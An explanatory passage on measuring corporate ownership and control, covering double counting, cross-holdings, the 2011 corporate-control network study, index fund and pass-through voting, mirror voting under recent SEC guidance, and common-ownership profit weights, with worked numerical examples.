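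A total can pass the check and still be wrong. If a database lists only half of C's owners, a researcher could count each one twice and still get 100%. A total below 100% may be correct if some owners are unknown or a chain ends at a foundation.

The check also does not apply to chances of being decisive. For the three shareholders with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, the absolute Banzhaf indices add up to 150%. The total can exceed 100% because two shareholders can both be decisive in the same vote. To estimate a group's influence, one should change all its members' votes together and count how often the outcome changes, instead of adding their separate scores.

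### Votes on lent shares

Large investors earn fees by lending shares, often to traders who sell them and hope to buy replacements for less before the loan ends. Suppose a company has 1 million shares. A pension fund lends 50,000 of them to a trader, who sells them to an insurer. The pension fund still lists 50,000 shares among its assets because it will get them back, and the insurer also lists 50,000. Investors' reported holdings now total 1.05 million shares, or 105% of the company.

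Counting the trader's financial stake as minus 50,000 shares brings the total back to 1 million, because the trader owes the pension fund that many shares, plus any dividends paid in the meantime. The trader can't have negative votes, however. Votes normally go with the shares, so the insurer can vote and the pension fund cannot. To vote, the pension fund would have to recall the loan before the record date, when the company fixes the list of who may vote.

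Brokers keep many customers' shares in a common pool, so a broker that has lent out part of the pool may still send voting forms to every customer and then receive instructions for more votes than it has. Brokers and vote counters try to catch this double counting before the meeting, but researchers who add up investors' published holdings have to catch it themselves. The double counting can be large. In January 2021, traders had sold short more shares in the video-game retailer GameStop than were available to trade, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.

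A votes map should therefore credit whoever can vote the shares on the record date. That may be a borrower who has kept the shares and can vote them without gaining or losing anything from the company's performance.

### When two companies own each other

Suppose companies A and B (not the ones in the test chain) own 20% of each other. Person P owns the other 80% of A, and person Q owns the other 80% of B. P's claim on A's profits is more than 80%, because some of the money that goes from A to B returns to A.

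If A earns $100, B earns nothing, and both pay out everything they receive, A first pays $80 to P and $20 to B. B pays $16 of that to Q and $4 back to A, which pays P another $3.20. The next round brings P about 13 cents, and later rounds add almost nothing. Each round is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the one before, so the totals are:

- P's claim on A: 0.8 / (1 − 0.04) = 83.3%
- Q's claim on A: (0.8 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.04) = 16.7%

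| Holder | Direct stake in A | Full claim on A |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 83.3% |
| Q | 0% | 16.7% |
| Company B | 20% | 20.8% |
| Company A, through B | 0% | 4.2% |
| People only | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone | 100% | 125% |

The two people's claims add up to 100%. The companies' 25% is the same money on its way to P and Q.

These figures measure profits. P wins every vote at A with 80% of the shares, so Q's 16.7% of the profits gives it no control over A. If A and B instead owned 51% of each other, P and Q could still claim all the profits, but neither could win a vote, and the directors of the two companies could keep each other in office. Many countries restrict a subsidiary's right to vote shares in its parent for this reason. The 100% check would not reveal the problem, because the profit shares would still add up to 100%.

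For a larger network, one can put all the direct stakes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each holder and a column for each company. If C stands for this matrix and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the full claims are:

C(I − C)⁻¹ = C + C² + C³ + …

The first term contains the direct stakes. C² contains the stakes held through one intermediate company, C³ those held through two, and so on. The series adds up the stakes along every route from a holder to a company, including routes that go round a loop any number of times. For a few companies, a spreadsheet can add terms until the total stops changing.

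According to Glattfelder and Battiston's 2009 paper, the total is always finite if no group of companies is entirely owned by its own members. If companies A and B owned 100% of each other, A's $100 would circulate between them forever and never reach a person.

Vanguard, the American fund manager, can look like such a loop because its funds own it, while it manages the funds and votes the shares they hold. If a table lists the funds as holding 100% of Vanguard and Vanguard as holding 100% of the funds, the sum grows without limit. Such a table wrongly mixes ownership with management. On the money map, savers own the funds and the funds own Vanguard, so there is no loop. On the votes map, the funds' shares in other companies appear once, under Vanguard, except those whose votes it lets savers direct.

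### The 2011 map of corporate control

Loops were the main technical problem for Vitali and colleagues when they tried to measure control over 43,060 transnational corporations. From the 2007 Orbis database, they selected companies that held at least 10% of the shares of companies in more than one country. They then traced every recorded owner above these corporations and every holding below them. The resulting network had 600,508 companies and shareholders and about a million links.

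They wanted only one corporation from each group, to avoid counting a parent and its subsidiaries separately. For example, the Coca-Cola Company owned shares in a bottler, Coca-Cola Hellenic, which owned another bottler in Austria, and only the American company stayed on the list. But this filter removed a company only if the owner at the top of its group was publicly traded. Their ranking of holders therefore includes both Capital Group, a private American fund manager, in second place and its subsidiary Capital Group International in 49th.

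Their main calculation used a threshold model, in which a holder with more than half of a company's shares has 100% of the control and everyone else has none. *The Global Network of Corporate Control* (Compston, 2013) explains that if nobody has a majority, each holder's control equals its percentage of the shares. Under this model, the person in the test chain has 100% control of A, 40% of B and 12% of C. A holder's score is the total revenue of all the corporations below it, each weighted by the holder's control over that corporation.

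A loop inflates these scores. Suppose two companies each have $1 of revenue and own half of each other. Each company's score is its own $1 plus half of the other's score, which already includes half of the first company's score. Both scores come to $2, so they total $4 even though the companies have only $2 of revenue between them. If they owned 90% of each other and control were proportional to shares, each would score $10.

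Vitali and colleagues corrected for this by deleting every link back to a company before calculating its score, so that no company could gain control over its own revenue. When two companies each own half of the other, each company's score falls to $1.50, which is its own $1 plus half of the other's.

They illustrated the method with six firms, each worth 1. Firm 1 is at the top, firms 2 to 5 own most of each other, and firm 6 is at the bottom. The scores include each firm's own value.

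| Firm | Uncorrected | Loops removed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 49.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 55.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 (bottom) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 188.0 | 25.8 | 21.3 |

Firm 5 has an uncorrected score of 55 in a network worth 6, and removing the loops reduces it to 4.7.

The final column also corrects firm 1's score. Judging by the figures, firm 1 owns 10% of firm 2 and nothing else, yet its score after loops are removed is still 6, the value of the entire network. Vitali and colleagues considered this obviously wrong as a measure of control. They instead gave firm 1 its own value plus a tenth of firm 2's corrected score, which makes 1.5. Compston found it unclear why the problem arises. It arises because firm 1 is the only owner outside the loop, so all the profits eventually reach it, however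 small its stake. A score of 6 is therefore correct for profits, even though a 10% holder may be unable to settle a single decision.

Even after the correction, the final scores add up to 21.3, more than three times the value of the six firms, because several holders can have power over the same firm and each gets credit for it. The scores can rank holders, but their sum does not correspond to any amount of revenue.

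### What the headline figures mean

The 2011 study's best-known results are shares of such a sum. The top 737 holders had 80% of the sum of all control scores, which is different from controlling 80% of the corporations' revenue.

The same applies to the study's most famous group. Vitali and colleagues found a core of 1,318 companies, including 295 of the transnational corporations, in which every company owned part of every other, directly or through a chain. Core companies together held about three-quarters of the core's shares. Of the top holders, 147 belonged to the core and together had 38% of the summed control. Vitali and colleagues called these 147 an economic "super-entity". According to Faust's *Global Corporate Control* (2014), much of the press took this to mean that 147 financial groups rule the world.

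When one of the 147 companies owns part of another, both get credit for the companies further down the chain. Holders outside the group also get overlapping credit, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether 38% is too high. It probably is, because the overlap should be greatest where companies own the most of each other.

The result did not depend much on how Vitali and colleagues converted shares into control. They also tried a model in which control is always proportional to shares and one that favours a holder whose stake is much larger than the others. The number of holders with 80% of the control ranged from 648 to 763 across the three models. This is good evidence that control scores are concentrated. But all three models used the same ownership data and gave several holders credit for the same companies, so their agreement is not evidence against errors caused by the data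 or the double counting.

In *The Architecture of Power*, Glattfelder and Battiston (2019) warn that individual scores cannot be added up because they overlap. In their example, 27 firms are worth 27 in total, but their scores add up to 122.2. To score a group, they treat its members as one holder and ignore the stakes the members have in each other. In the test chain, adding A's 12% of C to B's 30% gives 42%, but as a group the two companies have 30%.

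They applied this to the whole Orbis network for each year from 2007 to 2012. By 2012, the network had 35.8 million companies and shareholders. They defined the super-entity as the highest-scoring 5% of the core, which was between 101 and 150 holders depending on the year. Together, these holders could influence between 15% and 20% of the network's revenue.

That is about half the earlier figure, but the drop doesn't show how much double counting the 2011 study contained, because the new figure is a share of revenue, covers a far larger network, and treats control as proportional to shares throughout. Gaps in the ownership data also lower the new figure, since 17% to 19% of revenue has no recorded owner. The new figure is still the better one to quote for a group, because it never counts a company's revenue twice.

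The 2019 method also handles loops more simply. It follows each route down from a holder and stops when it would reach the same company again. In the six-firm example, firm 5 scores 3.05, compared with 3.71 under the 2011 correction, with its own value excluded from both scores. But stopping early makes the method unsuitable for measuring claims on profits. In another example, a shareholder owns half of each of two companies, which own the other halves of each other. The shareholder is the only outside owner and can claim all the profits, but scores only 1.5 out of 2.

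*Economic relativity* (2025) proposes another way to value a group of connected companies. It reports average double counting of 14%, compared with 28% for a traditional matrix method. The test used only simulated companies, and a total 14% too high would still fail the 100% check.

### Fund managers and custodians as controllers

The ten highest holders in the 2011 ranking were all financial companies. Barclays came first, with 4% of the summed control. When the data were collected, it owned Barclays Global Investors, a large index fund manager that it sold to BlackRock in 2009. Critics objected that such companies hold shares for other people and don't control the businesses they invest in.

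Whether this is a mistake depends on the kind of institution. A fund manager belongs on the map of votes but not on the map of money, and a central share depository belongs on neither. Yet the Depository Trust Company, such a depository, whose nominee is Cede & Co., ranks 39th, just above the insurer MassMutual.

Glattfelder and Battiston replied in 2019 that Orbis records voting rights whenever possible, which should avoid the problem of custodians. Evidently it doesn't always, since their list of holders that stayed in the super-entity for all six years includes Japan Trustee Services Bank, which existed mainly to look after securities for other institutions' clients.

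Better data would take a lot of work. The sociologist John Scott told the British government in 2017 that share registers do not show who has voting power in large companies. A pension fund typically splits its shares among two or three managers who also act for other funds, so a manager can accumulate a block of 3% to 6% of a company's votes without appearing on the register. Scott's research suggested that the only way to find these blocks was to investigate each nominee and custodian account and question the managers.

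Compston makes a different objection, that the models give some control to stakes far too small to have any, such as 0.2%. Compston concludes that the core may be smaller and weaker than it appears, or may not exist as a single core. Ignoring stakes below 10% or 20% would remove the trivial ones, but also most fund managers' stakes in large companies, including some that decide close votes.

Adding up several asset managers' votes also assumes that they vote the same way. Mallow (2019), in *Asset Management, Index Funds and Theories of Corporate Control*, argues that asset managers are minority shareholders with limited voting power, that their voting records differ and that they do not coordinate. Mallow was a senior executive at BlackRock and presents the industry's side, but some evidence in the 2011 study by Vitali and colleagues also suggests that voting records differ. The study cites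 research in which Fidelity's fund opposed company managers in only 33% of the votes examined, while eleven other funds did so in more than 60% on average.

Faust likewise argues that the 2011 study does not support the idea of coordinated control by the financial industry. Vitali and colleagues had not claimed that it did. They wrote that no study had shown or ruled out that the super-entity ever acted as a bloc, though they worried that links among its members could reduce competition. If three managers each hold 8% of a company's votes, they hold 24% together, but that total measures their control only over decisions on which they agree.

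### Two safe ways to report a total

The simplest method is to credit only the people at the top. For profits, this means calculating C(I − C)⁻¹ and adding up the rows that belong to people. Their rows need no correction for loops, because nobody owns a person and no money flows back through them. Together with the separate lines for states, foundations and unknown owners, these rows should come to 100%.

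*Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) counts ultimate owners separately from the companies in between. It found that 57% of the outlets it studied had a single ultimate owner, with 39% owned directly and 18% through a chain. An outlet with five holding companies above it still counts once. The Network Power Index, which *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) also uses, likewise attributes influence only to the owners at the top.

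However, Abeltino and colleagues point out that tracing control to an ultimate owner overlooks minority shareholders and intermediaries that may have influence of their own. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing information on the beneficial ownership of investment funds* notes that few savers in ordinary retail funds hold enough to be reportable owners. Savers in these funds therefore usually have to enter the table as a group, with a total taken from the fund's own holdings.

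The alternative is to report each layer separately and never add layers together. Suppose people own 40% of a company directly, an index fund owns 35%, and a pension plan's trustees own 25%. The index fund's manager votes all of the fund's shares and, under a contract with the trustees, 15 of their 25 percentage points.

| What the row counts | Who gets the credit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on profits | Direct shareholders 40%, fund savers 35%, pension members 25% | 100% |
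| Legal ownership | Direct shareholders 40%, index fund 35%, pension trustees 25% | 100% |
| Votes | Direct shareholders 40%, fund manager 50%, pension trustees 10% | 100% |

Direct shareholders appear in every row because they own their shares without an intermediary. Each row adds up to 100% by itself, and together the rows show that people have a claim on all the profits while one manager casts half the votes. Adding the index fund's 35% to its savers' 35% would count the same shares twice.

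## How much of savers' say passes through index and pension funds

As in the nurse's chain, savers in an index fund keep the profits while the fund's manager casts the votes. Institutions such as fund managers and pension funds control the votes of about 71% of the shares in listed US companies, according to Griffin's *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026).

Pension trustees also vote on other people's behalf, and American law requires them to serve their members' interests, which can differ from what those members want. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly 2026), a speech by an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces current practice to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor. The letter treated voting as part of managing a plan's assets, which managers must do for "the exclusive benefit of plan participants". A trustee who knows that most members want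 a company to cut its emissions must therefore still ask whether the cuts would be good for their pensions. More recently, a federal court in Texas held that the people running American Airlines' retirement plan had breached their duty of loyalty by not challenging BlackRock's environmental and social activism.

### Three managers with a quarter of the votes

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate index investing. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts their combined holdings at nearly 20% of the US stock market. *$15.8 Trillion*, a blog post based on the three firms' Form 13F filings for the end of 2025, gives Vanguard about 11%, BlackRock 9% and State Street 5%. These add up to 25%, which is higher than the paper's figure, so the post is better as a rough guide to the firms' relative sizes than to their total.

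At large companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast a larger share of the votes than the share of stock they hold. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that the three cast an average of about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and estimated that this could grow to 40%. Their share of the votes is larger partly because fund managers vote nearly all their shares, while individual shareholders vote about 32% of theirs. If the three managers hold 20% of a company's shares and vote them all, and everyone else votes three-quarters of the remaining 80%, the managers cast 20 of every 80 votes, or 25%.

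The law professor John Coates warned in 2018 that a dozen or fewer people would soon control most US public companies, and called this "a legitimacy and accountability issue of the first order". Bebchuk and Hirst share his concern about concentration, but also argue that index managers have too little reason to use their power well.

Index fund managers gain little from overseeing companies well, because their fees are often only 0.03% to 0.05% a year. Suppose a fund with a 0.04% fee has $1 billion in a company, and better oversight would raise the company's value by 1%. The savers would gain $10 million, but the manager's fees would rise by only $4,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without doing any work. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) cites Bebchuk and Hirst's estimate that for every $1 billion invested in a company, BlackRock spends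 less than $5,000 and four working days a year on overseeing it. Vanguard and State Street spend about half as much.

Vanguard also has a large voting workload. In 2025, it voted on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals from shareholders of US companies. When dissident investors ran their own candidates for company boards that year, Vanguard voted for 8.6% of them, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%, according to Goswami's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (2025).

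These figures could reflect a manager's wish to avoid trouble or a belief that the proposals are bad. What happens after a vote is better evidence. ECGI's *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal*, a summary of research on board elections, reports that a director is more than twice as likely to leave after an actively managed fund votes against them as after an index fund does. The researchers attribute this to active funds being able to sell their shares, whereas index funds have to keep them. Whether index funds make companies worse run is disputed. ECGI's *Index Funds Get a Bad Rap* describes a reanalysis that rejects the best-known evidence that they do.

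Someone estimating savers' influence does not have to settle this dispute, because savers' wishes might make no difference however forcefully or weakly managers use their votes.

### Defining and estimating the pass-through rate

The pass-through rate is the share of the preferences reaching a layer that it carries on to the next. For a fund, one can estimate it by comparing two changes:

pass-through rate = change in the fund's support for a proposal ÷ change in its savers' support

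If savers' support for emissions targets rises from 40% to 60%, and the fund goes from casting 10% of its votes for them to casting 15%, the share of the change passed through is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Savers' support should be weighted by how much money each has in the fund when the question is about votes, and each saver should count equally when it is about people.

Agreement between a fund's votes and its savers' views is not by itself evidence of pass-through. A fund that always votes with company management has a pass-through rate of zero, no matter how often its savers agree with its votes.

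In practice, an estimate takes three steps:

1. Find out what savers want, from a survey, from the voting policies they choose or from their votes on shares they own directly.
2. Collect the fund's votes on the same kinds of proposal. US funds have to publish theirs.
3. Check whether funds whose savers are more supportive also vote in favour more often, or whether one fund's votes change after its savers' views do.

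Comparing across funds is easier, but it cannot show whether managers respond to savers or savers pick managers they agree with. Savers can have influence either way, but to pick a different manager they have to move their money, which many members of workplace pensions cannot easily do.

### Do funds vote as their investors do?

*Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?* (Zytnick 2022) provides the best evidence on US mutual funds. It uses confidential records from Broadridge, which handled shareholder voting for nearly all US brokers. The records cover 2015 to 2017 and include 80.2 million accounts that owned mutual funds. About one in six of those accounts also owned company shares directly, so Zytnick could compare how some investors voted their own shares with how their funds voted.

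The comparison of individuals' and funds' votes used proposals about social responsibility, since these depend more on values than on details about one company. Overall, individuals and funds voted similarly. Across 800 funds, a 10-point difference in investors' average support was associated with a 9-point difference in their fund's support, which looks like a pass-through rate of about 90%.

Nearly all of that came from funds that advertise environmental, social and governance (ESG) aims. Both these funds and their investors supported such proposals more than others did. Once Zytnick accounted for the difference between ESG funds and the rest, the estimated rate fell to 0.6%. In most cases, a fund's votes gave no information about what its investors wanted.

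The estimate's margin of error allows for a true rate anywhere from about -40% to 40%. When Zytnick weighted each account by how much of the fund it owned, the rate was 47%, even after accounting for ESG funds. People with more money in a fund also tended to have views closer to the fund's, perhaps because they choose more carefully or because managers pay more attention to them.

Another weakness is that only 8.2% of individual investors in the average fund had voted shares of their own in the three years. Adjusting for differences between voters and non-voters barely changed individuals' average support for management, and Zytnick found the same pattern using presidential votes in people's neighbourhoods. The paper's latest version, from October 2024, still finds no relation between funds' votes and their customers' votes outside small ESG funds.

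Comparing funds would miss a change that affected them all. If every saver came to care more about the climate and every manager responded, the differences between funds could stay the same. Zytnick cites a 2014 study by Aggarwal, Erel and Starks that found a positive relationship between fund voting and public opinion over time. A rate near zero is therefore a reasonable estimate when one fund's savers disagree with those in other funds, but probably too low when opinion shifts across the whole country.

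### A pension fund that asked its members

Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets studied a much more direct method in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021). A Dutch pension fund for shop workers gave its members a real vote on whether it should do more to press companies on selected United Nations development goals. About two-thirds of voters were in favour, including many who expected it to reduce returns. Support remained strong in a second survey, after the fund had carried out the decision.

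Members' votes determined what the fund did, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On this question, the fund passed on the majority's wishes almost completely. But the third or so who were not in favour got the same policy as everyone else, and the result reflects only the members who answered.

A majority vote also makes the pass-through rate depend on how close the vote is. If support had been 57% instead of 67%, the policy would have been the same, but a drop from 55% to 45% would have reversed it. If a fund can instead split its votes in proportion to its savers' wishes, every point of support counts equally.

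### Vanguard Investor Choice

Pass-through voting splits a fund's votes among its savers. Each saver chooses a voting policy, and the fund votes that saver's portion of its shares accordingly. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

Vanguard started its Investor Choice programme in 2023. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151 billion took part in 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion in 2025. The programme covers funds worth about $4 trillion, so participants hold just under 4% of the eligible money. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that about 20 million investors would be eligible in 2026, which means about 2.5% of them took part. Vanguard's stewardship staff, who also handle its talks with companies, decide how to vote for everyone who doesn't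 choose.

Participants pick one of five voting policies, and their choice applies to every company in the fund. The table shows what share of participating assets each policy attracted and how often its votes differed from Vanguard's own. Brav and colleagues calculated the differences from 12,769 votes between July 2024 and June 2025 at companies in eight Vanguard funds. The contested votes are the 302 in which ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, opposed the company's management.

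| Policy | Chosen in 2023 | Chosen in 2026 | Differs from Vanguard, all votes | Differs, contested votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 38% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 36% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Egan-Jones "wealth-focused" | not offered | 22% | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 12% | 28.3% | 49.7% |
| Mirror other shareholders | not offered | 1% | not measured | not measured |

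In 2023 the remaining 2% went to a policy of not voting, which Vanguard replaced with mirroring in 2025. Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis are advisory firms like ISS. Far more money is now taking part, so the large fall in the ESG policy's share may not mean that savers changed their minds. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

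The table allows a rough estimate of the programme's effect. With the 2026 choices, about 5% of participants' votes would differ from Vanguard's own, or 16% on contested questions. Participants hold just under 4% of the eligible assets, so the programme changes about 0.2% of the eligible funds' votes, or 0.6% on contested questions. If those funds own 10% of a company, the programme changes the votes of about 0.06% of the company's shares on a contested question. The effect is small because few savers take part and most of their money is under policies that nearly always match Vanguard's votes.

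Savers' say could grow. Vanguard plans to let investors in all its US equity index funds choose voting policies in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for another $120 billion in those funds. Brav and colleagues calculated that sixteen close votes in 2024 and 2025 would have gone the other way if the choices made in the pilot had applied to all of Vanguard's index money. In 2024, two shareholder proposals that Vanguard supported would have failed, because so many participants had chosen to follow company boards. In 2025, shareholders challenging management would have won votes they lost when Vanguard voted against them.

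BlackRock's programme is larger, with $812 billion participating out of $3.65 trillion. But most of BlackRock's clients are institutions, and fewer than 5% of the individual accounts it invited have enrolled. Stated interest is much higher. In a mid-2026 Ipsos survey for Vanguard, 55% of investors expressed strong interest in having such a choice (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

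### When the employer chooses

Nearly 80 sponsors of workplace retirement plans, usually employers, also take part in Investor Choice, on behalf of more than a million plan members. A year earlier, participating sponsors represented just over 100,000 members, according to Vanguard's 2025 report. The people running a plan can choose a policy themselves or let each member choose.

These members outnumber the investors in Vanguard's count of participants, so if most sponsors choose for everyone, most people with money in the programme have made no choice. Consistent with this, the average participant's stake rose from about $110,000 in 2025 to about $298,000 in 2026, presumably because some of the new participants are retirement plans.

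If the nurse's employer chose the board-aligned policy, the statistics would record a choice for the nurse's money, although the decision would have moved from the fund manager to the employer. The nurse might gain some say if the employer consulted its staff, but otherwise would have no more than before. An estimate of savers' influence should therefore count sponsors' choices separately and include how many sponsors let their members decide.

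### Is choosing from a menu influence?

A saver who switches from the board-aligned policy to the ESG policy changes how their portion of the fund votes, so they have some influence by the test of changed wishes. That influence is limited, because no policy on the menu lets the nurse ask for cheaper syringes, or support a company's directors but oppose its chief executive's pay.

Policies also combine issues that a saver may not connect. Glass Lewis's ESG policy opposes keeping the same auditor for 20 years or more, and it differed from Vanguard on 44% of auditor votes. A saver who chose the policy because of climate change has probably also voted against many auditors. Brav and colleagues also looked at 1,014 votes on directors in which the ESG policy departed from Glass Lewis's standard advice. In 350 of them, they found no reason for the difference in the published guidelines, so even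 a saver who had read the guidelines could not have predicted those votes.

Vanguard decides which voting policies to offer and what happens to savers who don't choose. Both are forms of the agenda-setting power that Bachrach and Baratz described. A longer list of policies would fit more savers' views, but fewer savers would read it.

For the fund as a whole, the pass-through rate combines savers who choose with those who don't:

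overall rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of money for which savers have chosen a policy, a is how closely those policies follow their wishes, and b is how much the manager responds to the other savers. Suppose p is 4% and a is 100%. If the manager ignores the other savers, the overall rate is 4%. If b is 20%, it is about 23%. At current levels of participation, the manager's default behavior affects the overall rate far more than the menu of policies does.

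### The SEC's guidance of December 2026

American managers have generally acted as though they had to vote every share. On 1 December 2026, the SEC told them that they don't. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* covers index funds and other funds that follow a formula. Their managers can agree to any of these arrangements:

- not voting at all
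- voting only "abstain", which helps a company reach the minimum attendance for a valid meeting
- voting only on certain matters, such as mergers or contested board elections
- mirror voting, which means splitting the fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes
- pass-through voting

The guidance permits these arrangements but does not require them. The manager has to disclose the arrangement fully and get the client's informed consent. Legally, though, the client is the fund, and the fund's board sets the scope of the manager's authority. If a few board members agree, a manager could therefore stop voting, even if most savers would object.

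### Who gains when an index fund steps back

An index fund's savers get the votes it gives up only if it passes them through. Suppose an index fund holds 20% of a company, the founder 30%, active funds 25% and individuals 25%. Everyone votes all their shares except the individuals, who vote 32% of theirs.

| Holder | Shares | Votes if the index fund decides for itself | Votes if it stays away or mirrors |
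|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 30% | 36.1% | 47.6% |
| Active funds | 25% | 30.1% | 39.7% |
| Individuals | 25% | 9.6% | 12.7% |
| Index fund | 20% | 24.1% | 0% |

The last column counts only votes that reflect a holder's own decision. Staying away and mirroring have the same effect, because mirroring adds votes to both sides in proportion. Every other voter's weight rises by about a third, and the largest holder gains the most. The founder needs about 22% of the other votes to win when the index fund decides its own vote, but less than 5% when the fund stays away or mirrors.

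In *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, Macey (2026) defends this kind of shift, arguing that engaged investors with a view about the company should decide. The argument is reasonable when the other shareholders are active funds that have studied the company, but weaker when the shift mainly benefits a founder who wants to keep control.

The two methods have different effects when the law counts shares that nobody voted. A merger usually needs support from more than half of all shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. *Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) proposes testing neutrality by checking whether the result matches the one the other shareholders would have reached if they owned the whole company. The next table applies that test to two possible merger votes at a company where an index fund holds 20 of 100 shares.

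| How the other 80 shares vote | Fund stays away | Fund mirrors | Neutral result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 for, 16 against, 16 unvoted | 48%, fails | 63%, passes | 60%, passes |
| 36 for, 12 against, 32 unvoted | 36%, fails | 51%, passes | 45%, fails |

If the fund doesn't vote, the first merger fails, although most of the other shares support it. If the fund mirrors the vote, the second merger passes, because the fund copies only the shareholders who voted. Atkinson and Macey propose that the fund also leave the same proportion of its shares unvoted as the other shareholders do. In the second case, it would cast 9 votes for and 3 against and leave 8 unvoted, bringing total support to 45%.

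Voting "abstain" instead makes many proposals harder to pass. US state law requires these proposals to win a majority of the shares present at the meeting, and an abstaining share counts as present. Suppose an index fund abstains with 20 of the 100 shares present, and the other 80 split 48 to 32 in favour. The proposal has 60% support among those 80 shares, but it fails because 48 is not a majority of 100. To pass it, supporters would need more than 62.5% of the other 80 shares. Abstaining therefore protects management from shareholder proposals, even though the fund appears to take no side.

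Hu and colleagues tested how much such effects would have mattered by recounting about 645,000 votes held at US companies between 2005 and 2025. In their June 2026 draft, mirroring would have changed only 12 results, and about one meeting in ten would have had too few shares present if index funds had stayed away. After revising their method, they found that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of results, possibly far less. The SEC cites their revised estimate that about 3% of meetings would have had too few shares present. Mirroring still changes fewer results than following management or a voting adviser would.

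The number is small partly because most shareholder votes are not close. The recount also assumes that everyone else would have voted as they did. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) argues that mirror voting could change other investors' behaviour. If the index fund in this company mirrors and all other shareholders vote, an activist who buys 8% of the shares gets 10% of the votes. This makes votes cheaper to buy for anyone who wants to influence the company, including people whose aims the fund's savers would oppose.

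## When the same investors own competing firms

An index fund may affect how companies behave even if it never votes or contacts them. A fund that tracks the whole stock market owns shares in nearly every large airline. If one airline wins passengers by cutting fares, much of its gain comes at the expense of other airlines in the fund, and the airlines' combined profits can fall. Managers who want to serve the fund therefore have a reason to compete less. Economists use the term common ownership for cases where the same investors own shares in competing firms. At the end of 2016, seven investors together held 49.55% of American Airlines, and all seven were also among Southwest's ten largest shareholders, according to *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017).

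Common ownership can weaken competition without anyone giving an instruction. Azar and colleagues point out that winning customers can take unpleasant work, such as price wars. An investor with money in only one airline will push its managers to do that work, but an investor in all of them has little reason to. Pay can have the same effect. *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) cites research by Miguel Antón and co-authors, who found that executives' wealth depends less on their own firm's performance when its owners also have large stakes in competitors.

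### The profit weight

Julio Rotemberg set out the theory in 1984, and Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop gave it its usual notation in 2000. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, reduce it to two assumptions. Investors want the highest total profit from all their shares, and a firm's managers try to maximize a weighted sum of their investors' profits. The weight that managers give an investor is its control weight. Under these assumptions, firm f values a dollar of firm g's profits at:

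profit weight = Σ (control weight in f × stake in g) ÷ Σ (control weight in f × stake in f)

Both sums run over all of f's investors. A profit weight of 0 means f cares only about its own profits, and a weight of 1 means it acts as if the two firms had merged.

Suppose a fund holds 20% of both f and g, a founder holds 30% of f only, and small shareholders hold the rest. If control is proportional to stakes, the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bottom is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.13, so f values a dollar of g's profits at about 31 cents. The small shareholders have almost no effect because the formula squares each of their stakes. If 100,000 people share the other 50% of f equally, they add only 0.0000025 to the bottom.

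Now suppose a price cut would earn f an extra $10 million and cost g $40 million. At a weight of 0.31, g's loss counts as $12.3 million, so f doesn't cut its price. The result depends on the assumptions about control.

| How stakes become control of f | Fund : founder | Profit weight on g | Does f cut its price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stakes | 20 : 30 | 0.31 | No |
| Equal say for both large holders | 50 : 50 | 0.40 | No |
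| Shapley-Shubik index | 16 : 36 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Banzhaf index, with countless small holders | 0 : 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Founder's shares carry no votes | 100 : 0 | 1.00 | No |

The stakes are the same in every row, so a share register alone can't tell us whether f will compete.

The weights also differ by direction. The fund is g's only large holder, so under proportional control g gives f's profits a weight of 1, although f gives g's only 0.31. The fund could have this effect with less than 20%. Backus and colleagues show that holders with 1% of each firm would produce a weight of 1 if all other stakes were tiny. If those holders instead had 2% of the rival, the firm would value a dollar of the rival's profit as much as two dollars of its own, and would gain by giving its profits to the rival. Much of the research assumes proportional control, but Backus and colleagues know of no model of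 shareholder voting that leads to it.

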